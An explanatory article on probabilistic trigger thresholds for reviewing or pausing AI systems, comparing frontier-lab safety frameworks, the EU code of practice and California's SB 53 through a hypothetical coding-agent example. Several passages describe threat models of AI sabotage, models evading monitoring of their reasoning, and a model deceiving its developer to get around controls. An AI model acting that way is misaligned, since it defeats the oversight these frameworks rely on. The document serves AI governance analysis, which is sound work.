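# Probabilistic trigger thresholds for pausing or reviewing AI deployments

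## What a probabilistic trigger is

A probabilistic trigger is a rule, set in advance, that an organisation will review an AI system, escalate the decision or pause the system if the forecast probability of a stated event passes a stated level. A review is a closer examination. Escalation sends the decision to a higher authority or brings in stronger safeguards, and a pause stops use or training until the system meets stated conditions. Aviation regulators use numerical limits on the chance of catastrophic failure, whereas AI companies' thresholds are mostly written descriptions of what a model can do.

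Take a hypothetical company that runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes customers' software with little supervision. The company most wants to avoid a major customer breach that the agent causes. Its warning sign is much more common: an unauthorised action in a session, such as opening a file of passwords that the task did not call for. Most of these actions hurt nobody, but a rise in their number suggests that a breach has become more likely. One complete trigger for the agent would be:

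> Each Monday the risk team forecasts the probability that the coding agent will cause a major customer breach within the next 90 days. If that probability is above 2%, the head of security cuts off the agent's access to customers' live systems the same day.

The rule has six parts: an event (the breach), a time window (90 days), a source for the forecast (the risk team), a probability level (2%), an action (cutting off access) and a person with authority to act (the head of security). If the company leaves one of them vague, people will argue about it when they need to act. Both "major" and "cause" need definitions. A major breach could be, for example, one that exposes confidential records on at least 1,000 people. The window changes what the level means, since a steady 2% every 90 days comes to about 8% over a year. Naming the source in advance keeps the company from looking for a lower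 forecast after seeing a high one. Naming one person matters because a pause costs money, and a committee can delay it by asking for more data. A practical rule would also include a restart condition, which states what the company must show before the agent gets its access back. The 2% is only an illustration.

### Forecasts, averages and alarms

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event that will either happen or not. If the risk team forecasts a 2% chance of a breach in each of 100 different 90-day periods, about two of those periods should contain a breach. One period without a breach gives the company almost no evidence about whether 2% was right.

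Forecasting a count requires a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value of an unknown quantity. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that such forecasts have replaced single-number ones in many uses in weather, climate and economics. Suppose the team forecasts how many sessions next week will contain an unauthorised action: 50% for none, 30% for one, 12% for two, 5% for three and 3% for four or more. The exceedance probability is the total probability of all values above a threshold. For a threshold of two, it is 5% plus 3%, or 8%. A rule that calls for a review whenever this figure passes 5% would therefore trigger one, even though the most likely outcome is a week with no unauthorised actions.

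An average would hide this. Suppose a second rule calls for a review if the probability of more than ten unauthorised actions next month is above 5%, and three forecasters submit these distributions:

| Forecaster | Possible counts next month | Average | Probability of more than ten | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (25%), 4 (50%), 5 (25%) | 4 | 0% | No |
| B | 2 (90%), 22 (10%) | 4 | 10% | Yes |
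| C | 8 (100%) | 8 | 0% | No |

A and B expect the same average number of unauthorised actions but fall on opposite sides of the trigger. B might have read about a new attack on coding agents and think it has a one in ten chance of working on this agent. C expects twice as many unauthorised actions as B but sees no danger of a bad month.

The difference is easier to miss with a yes-or-no event. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of a breach at 1%. The first is sure of the figure. The second thinks a new safeguard probably works, which would make the risk 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that it is broken, which would make the risk 9.1%. The second forecaster's average is also 1%, so a trigger set at 2% would fire for neither. A rule that fires on "more than a 5% chance that the true risk is above 2%" would fire for the second forecaster but not the first. That seems the better rule, at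 least for starting a review, because someone can test the safeguard. Whoever writes the trigger has to say whether it refers to the chance of a breach or the chance that the true risk is above a set level.

Forecasts are useful for triggers only if their probabilities are reliable. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of 200 events given a 10% probability, about 20 should occur. If 40 do, the forecasts are too low and any trigger that depends on them will fire too late. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that even a calibrated forecast can be uninformative if it lacks sharpness, which is how narrow or concentrated the forecast is.

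Suppose ten weeks in every 100 are bad, meaning they have more than two unauthorised actions. A forecaster who puts the chance of a bad week at 10% every week is perfectly calibrated. With a trigger set at 20%, this forecaster never sets off a review, and the company has ten misses, which are bad weeks when the trigger fails to fire. With a trigger set at 5%, it fires every week and produces 90 false alarms, which are firings in weeks that aren't bad. A second forecaster says 50% in 18 of the weeks, nine of which turn out bad, and about 1% in the other 82, one of which does. This forecaster is also calibrated, but at either level the trigger produces nine false alarms and one miss. This is why *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), drawing on work by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues, advises making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

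A probabilistic trigger will produce some false alarms. If the breach forecast is well calibrated and just above 2%, no breach would have followed in about 49 of every 50 cases even without the pause. A company should therefore not conclude after three uneventful pauses that the forecasters were wrong. If it can't accept this many false alarms, it should choose a higher threshold or a milder action before it adopts the rule.

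### Kinds of threshold

A company can also tie its actions to other quantities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sorted the options in a short brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Compute thresholds are based on the computing resources used to train a model. These are easy to measure, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But developers have learned to train capable models with less compute, so a compute limit can let a dangerous small model through and give evaluators too many harmless large ones to review. The brief recommends compute as a first filter at best. It is close to useless for the coding agent, since the training compute is the same whether the agent can only read code or has administrator rights on a bank's servers.

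Capability thresholds are abilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk without mitigation. One for the coding agent might be "can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help". The Forum found that these are the most common type of threshold in company frameworks and called them a compromise, because they are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. They don't account for the setting in which a model is used. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk and "not risks in themselves", because harm also depends on who uses the system, which targets they use it against, and what defences are in place.

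Risk thresholds set an explicit limit on estimated risk, usually stated as a probability and a size of harm. The 2% trigger is a risk threshold. The Forum's brief also mentions outcome-based thresholds, which list intolerable outcomes and the scenarios in which a model could cause them. Meta uses this approach.

The Forum's list omits indicator thresholds, though they matter a good deal in practice. An indicator is a measurable quantity used as a proxy for a risk, such as a test score or the rate of unauthorised actions per 10,000 sessions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI's framework at the time required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These figures are frequencies on a particular set of questions, not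 probabilities of harm, and someone still has to work out what a score of one in 20 implies for the chance of an attack.

The Forum accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to what happens in society, but calls them hard to implement because frontier AI lacks the historical data that aviation regulators rely on, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and interacts with people in ways that are difficult to model. Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable in return for which benefits, and the Forum thinks companies should not settle that question of values alone. In a longer report four months later, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum added that existing numerical estimates of AI risk often come from consulting experts and not from past events.

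These are good reasons, but they do not apply equally to every harm. There is no track record of novices starting pandemics with a model's help. The coding agent, however, runs many sessions, its unauthorised actions leave logs, and ordinary data breaches have a long history. This evidence is still patchy (Jackson, Raman and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record what part AI played), and a major breach may be too rare for the company to learn much from its own experience. Even so, a forecast of 1% or 3% for the agent would have some evidence behind it, so it seems reasonable to ask for probabilities there first.

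The Forum's longer report also shows where a probability could fit into existing practice. Companies typically apply two thresholds in sequence. A model that reaches the first, a capability threshold, gets a closer assessment and perhaps stronger safeguards. The second determines whether the company may deploy the model or train it further, given the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. A limit on residual risk could naturally be stated as a probability.

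### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Conditional promises to stop entered company policy in late 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable part as a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. A week later, the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, set out what any such policy should contain. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked for limits (the observations that would make further scaling unsafe), protections, evaluation procedures, a planned response that could include a pause, and accountability. METR was already worried about false alarms and was unsure whether anyone could build tests that caught early warning signs without triggering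 constantly. It also made an exception for a developer that considered its rivals' progress too dangerous. After exhausting other remedies, that developer might keep scaling if it said openly that doing so was no longer safe. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in the same period. Promises of this form, which begin "if an AI model has capability X", later became known as if-then commitments, the name used in the title of the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

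Governments took up the idea the following spring. On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text in the AGORA policy archive, also requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds and to monitor how close a model is to breaching them. If mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment, so they can use probabilities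 but don't have to. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### Thresholds without probabilities

Most AI thresholds today are not stated as probabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found none that expressed its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but did not state what probability of it the company would accept. Numerical thresholds for indicators were also rare, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on that criterion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks, unlike practice in aviation and nuclear power,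 typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Later revisions do not seem to have changed this much. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), still urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and in September Jackson, Raman and colleagues described the field's thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based.

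Several companies use the phrase "meaningful uplift" for the help a model gives an attacker, but two careful people can read the same test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed that line. The wording also makes the Seoul promise to monitor closeness hard to keep, because nobody can say how far a model is from "meaningful". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same two lead authors, argues that a quantitative threshold lets people know when they are approaching it, even under uncertainty. However, a forecast of 1.8% can look far more exact than the judgement behind it.

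A company can combine the two by setting a limit on risk, estimating which capabilities would breach that limit in a given deployment, and then testing for those capabilities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, deriving thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm (broadly, the probability of harm multiplied by its size). For AI systems that automate AI research, they instead base the threshold on the observed rate of AI progress.

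## What company frameworks and laws now use as triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published rules that tie the company's actions to what its models can do. California now requires the largest developers to have such rules, and a European code of practice calls for something similar. Most of these documents name an event and an action, as the coding agent's trigger does, but they usually describe the threshold in words instead of giving a probability. It is often unclear what evidence would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

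### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four thresholds. For each one, the company states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks a company that pauses by itself may let developers with weaker protections take the lead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The latest revision, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

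Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, get and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whose expertise only hundreds of people have.

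Another threshold concerns sabotage by the AI itself. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are good enough at acting alone and deceiving people that they could plausibly cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic defines the remaining threshold, on automated research, most precisely.

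Anthropic does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has reached a threshold, and says it can't yet do so in detail. Instead, its experts assemble the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

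Anthropic's planned responses are mostly safeguards and publications. For the lower weapons threshold, it will keep the protections it calls ASL-3, which include programs that screen prompts and answers, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. For the higher one, it will apply protections at least that strong to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. For sabotage, it promises to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. None of these responses is a pause, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It commits to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

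Several phrases in the policy imply a probability without stating it. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of such an attack at 0.10% without the model and 0.15% with it. The relative increase is 50%, which sounds significant, but the absolute increase is 0.05 percentage points, which may not. Anthropic doesn't say which comparison counts or how sure the developer has to be. Turning the phrase into a probabilistic trigger would require a baseline, a maximum increase and a level of confidence.

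### The AI research threshold

Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably has to do with the automation of AI research would also meet the threshold.

The policy defines this acceleration by two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI's overall capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

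Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Developers often describe progress as growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power they use with the efficiency of their algorithms. If both triple in a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In general, doubling the rate squares the yearly growth factor. Anthropic points out that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

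In July Anthropic also decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept AI progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. AI might then be responsible for most of the progress, but the steady trend might simply continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

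The word "expect" makes this threshold partly a forecast, but the policy gives no time window or probability. If a forecaster puts the chance of a doubling at 40% within one year and 70% within two, Anthropic expects a doubling under a rule of "more likely than not within two years", but not under the same rule with a one-year window. A company that wanted to act early could choose 20% within a year. All three readings are reasonable, and they could lead to action many months apart.

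Anthropic has already relied on this word. In November 2026 it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with the safety report on the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which is dated one day before it. In that report, Anthropic judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because only the one in the safety report is about a single model.

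Outside reviewers had trouble with the same question. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the investor filing, the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a good deal of unpublished data, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

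On the same day, AP (2026) reported an independent analysis which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This may not be the doubling described in the policy, which compares today's pace with progress made without significant help from AI. If AI tools were already speeding up the work a year ago, last year's pace is the wrong baseline for the policy's comparison.

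The staff-replacement route has a more concrete measure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal test called CoBench, in which a model tries to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could handle reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 is about 22 points short, a gap that could not be measured against the word "significantly". The 85% is an indicator threshold, a test score rather than the probability that a model can replace the staff. The test also covers only part of a researcher's job, since it leaves out choosing which problems to work on.

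Anthropic has several plans for models that reach this threshold, none of which requires it to slow down. It will complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, systematically assess its models' alignment, and build up its own team of attackers until they find more weaknesses than outsiders do. It will publish its progress on all of these, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

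Anthropic must arrange a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions. Redactions are significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can make that finding. The reviewer receives an almost complete text, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, though Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report.

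A smaller review trigger requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model it is using internally could pose sabotage or automated research risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic again makes that judgement itself.

### Probabilities in words: the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, covers the company's models as of 15 July. It gives its main claims about sabotage grades such as "low", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". On automated research, Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that it has no "consensus on a specific likelihood".

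The reasoning on sabotage nevertheless has the form of a calculation. Anthropic divides misalignment, meaning behaviour that people who fully understood it would find unethical or clearly objectionable, into types. Some types are known. Others are unknown and would show up either across a wide range of situations or only in particular ones. For each type, the risk is a product:

> risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

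The company then estimates the terms in words. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. If the models did have such misalignment, the company thinks safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

Two readers could get very different results from this without misreading the report. If one takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and assumes that safeguards would prevent 75% of the harm, the remaining risk is 1% × 25%, or 0.25% of the harm that the misalignment could do. If the other takes "very unlikely" to mean 10% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would prevent 55%, the result is 10% × 45%, or 4.5%, which is 18 times as much. A trigger set at 2%, as in the coding agent's case, would fire on the second estimate but not on the first.

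The overall ratings have the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that none of the four rose above "low". The rating for sabotage went up from "very low". Anthropic also raised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its screening programs. It rated automated research "low" but was less confident about that risk than in its first report, in February, partly because its models had become too good for its best tests to tell them apart.

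Mowshowitz could not find a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Anthropic thought its arguments about sabotage probably supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz read the same arguments and was inclined to say "medium". If both had given numbers, they could at least have found out whether they disagreed about the risk or about what the words meant.

The February report had drawn a stronger objection. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic's finding that its model had not reached the AI research threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A survey is a reasonable way to collect opinions, but it is thin evidence for a claim about catastrophic risk, especially when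 the respondents work for the company that would bear the consequences of a different answer.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote the *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, to manage the risks it considers most serious. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI says it will keep using and developing the *Preparedness Framework*, including where its own practices go beyond what the law requires.

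OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it. One that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Critical is also a pause trigger, because OpenAI is to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. In the self-improvement category, a model counts as Critical if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so OpenAI's is much harder to reach. OpenAI's speedup also has to be observed before it counts, unless the company first decides that it has a superhuman AI researcher.

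The newer framework sorts models into three tiers for each kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or some technical help with known attack methods. A tier 2 model can, for instance, automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model, given suitable tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a stated goal. For weapons, a tier 1 model gives minor help, a tier 2 model enables novices to make known agents, and a tier 3 model enables experts to develop highly dangerous new ones.

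The tiers for loss of control depend on how well a model works alone and how well it deceives people. A tier 2 model can do an expert's work on long tasks and reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has not settled on tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, and thinks monitoring after release may work better for that risk than testing before release.

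OpenAI says its cyber tiers seek "to quantify model capabilities" and that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks, but the tier descriptions contain no probabilities. The clearest numbers are in the definition of the harms that count, which include risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers only much larger harms, involving thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

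A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a level of harm. For the probability, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to "foreseeable and material risks". Depending on the reader, that could cover both a one in 100,000 chance and a one in 100 chance of 60 deaths in a year, or neither. A limit such as "no more than a 0.1% chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people" would remove the ambiguity, though OpenAI would then have to defend the 0.1%.

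OpenAI runs automated tests on each model before release and decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. On some tests, a score below the threshold means the model is probably below the tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore adds evidence from expert attackers, consultants and outside evaluators and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It treats the ability a model shows in testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more from the same model.

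If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. Probabilistic triggers would fit naturally among these conditions. For the coding agent, the entry might read: "This approval lapses if the forecast probability of a major breach within 90 days rises above 2%."

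OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a model is at tier 2. Under this rule-out standard, the model would get the safeguards for tier 2, whereas a company that waits for proof would leave it at tier 1. However, if the 10% is accurate, nine out of ten such models will get safeguards they don't need.

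A rule-out standard still needs a probability threshold, because no test can rule something out with certainty. OpenAI does not say whether "ruled out" means a chance below 10%, below 1% or below one in 1,000. It also presents the practice as an example of what it has done, not as a promise to do it every time.

Anthropic (2026) announced in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Under the current policy, that threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is. Unclear evidence therefore leaves the threshold uncrossed, although the company can choose to be more cautious.

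### Google DeepMind and Meta

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" as triggers. A model reaches the level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The level for cyberattacks has similar wording. Expected harm depends on probability as well as size, so these definitions are closer to a risk threshold than most. However, Google DeepMind doesn't say how much expected harm is enough. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of ten million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, and the framework doesn't specify whether either would count.

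Google DeepMind regularly tests its models against alert thresholds, set so that a model should trip them before it reaches a critical level. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company releases it. For automated AI research, the company also reviews safety cases before large-scale internal use. One of the critical levels for automated AI research applies to a model that has already been used to speed up AI progress substantially. This condition is easier to verify than Anthropic's, which uses the word "expect", but Google DeepMind will learn of the acceleration only once it is under way.

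Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 bases its triggers on outcomes. It rates a model's risk by how much the model would contribute to each of a set of catastrophic scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios and Meta can't mitigate the risk, the risk is critical and Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not make the scenario possible, the risk is high, and Meta doesn't release the model and limits access to a small group of staff. Otherwise, the risk is moderate, and Meta may release the model with suitable safeguards.

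Meta's rule applies only when its model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model does not meet that condition, even if its release would give many more people the ability to carry out the attack. A threshold on the total probability of an attack would account for this, because the probability would rise as more people got access, whichever company's model they used.

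### The European code and California's law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

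Under the safety chapter of the code, providers must define risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and providers can add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Providers must also include a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that may fail. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

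The code comes close to calling for numerical probabilities in two places. It directs providers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimates can be in words, such as "unlikely". It also directs them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and this estimate may be a probability distribution. The code permits, but does not require, providers to use such a distribution as a trigger. For example, a provider could start preparing the next tier's safeguards once the chance of reaching that tier within six months passes 20%.

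California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities and how they assess them. The law leaves the choice of thresholds to the companies and does not require anyone to pause.

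SB 53 is also the source of OpenAI's figures. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. For casualties, OpenAI's shorter version mentions only deaths, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people but killed nobody would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's.

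Some events trigger action automatically. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of these rules apply after something has already gone wrong.

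The law also requires companies to follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This may discourage companies from setting numerical triggers, because the state can check a promise to stop at a forecast of 2% much more easily than a promise to act on "significant" risk. Unless regulators ask every company for figures, the companies with the most precise triggers take the greatest legal risk.

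These triggers would not help much with the coding agent. A breach that exposed the records of 1,000 people would be a disaster for the customer but would fall far short of the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The company would need to write its own trigger and would be free to include a probability in it.

### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks is a December 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, which found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. They graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

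Most frameworks lacked quantitative limits on risk, clear capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's newer framework. Those documents would probably do somewhat better on measurable thresholds, because Anthropic defines doubled progress and OpenAI gives figures for harm. They would still fail the main criterion, because neither company gives a maximum probability for any harm.

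The table sorts the main triggers by how much of the decision they quantify. xAI's limits on test answers, described earlier, would also belong in the first group.

| Kind of trigger | Who uses it | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Anthropic | AI progress at double the normal rate, observed or expected, plausibly because of automation | Stronger security, fuller logging, outside review |
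| Numerical | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Numerical | California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer must publish and follow a framework |
| Verbal, with an implied probability | Anthropic | A model that could plausibly cause "substantially higher odds" of catastrophe | Anthropic reports on abilities, monitoring and risk |
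| Verbal, with an implied probability | Anthropic, as advice to the industry | A model able to help novices get and use weapons | A strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe |
| Verbal, with an implied probability | OpenAI | Residual risk above "acceptable levels" | No deployment without more safeguards |
| Verbal, with an implied probability | Google DeepMind | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | A safety case before release |
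| Verbal, with an implied probability | EU Code of Practice | Risk that the provider does not judge acceptable | More safeguards, restriction or withdrawal |
| Purely descriptive | Anthropic | A model that can stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist | Protections for more uses, advice to policymakers |
| Purely descriptive | OpenAI | A model that matches the description of a higher tier | A fresh look at safeguards and residual risk |
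| Purely descriptive | Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk | Development stops |

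## Choosing the event and the probability at which to act

None of these frameworks or laws includes a probability that the coding agent's company could copy, so the company has to choose its own. It first needs to define an event to which forecasters can sensibly assign a probability.

### A usable event

Somebody has to be able to tell, after the deadline, whether the event happened. "The agent becomes unsafe" is too vague, because two reasonable people could look at the same records and disagree. "The agent causes a major customer breach" would work once the company has defined "major" and "cause" and named the person who settles doubtful cases.

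A breach needs one deadline for when it begins and another for when it is confirmed. Attackers can be in a network for months before anyone notices, so a breach may have begun within the 90 days even if nobody has found it by the end of them. The company could count any breach that begins within the 90 days and that its investigators confirm within a further six months.

The forecast should also assume that the agent keeps its access. Otherwise, a forecaster who expects a pause will give a breach a low probability, and that low probability will stop the trigger from firing. The risk team should therefore estimate how likely the agent is to cause a major breach if it keeps its access for the next 90 days.

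The trigger also has to fire while there is still time to act. The company can cut off the agent's access in a day, but a new safeguard might take four months to build. If the risk is doubling every two months, it will quadruple in that time, so work on the safeguard has to start when the risk is at a quarter of the limit.

Engineers call this kind of allowance a safety margin. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests that AI developers keep one between their current model and a plausible version with dangerous abilities, and track it by testing the model on parts of the dangerous task or on easier substitutes. It notes that fasteners in critical structures often have a safety factor of four or more. AI developers have much less evidence for choosing a factor, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,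 2026) finds that developers' thresholds often include no margin.

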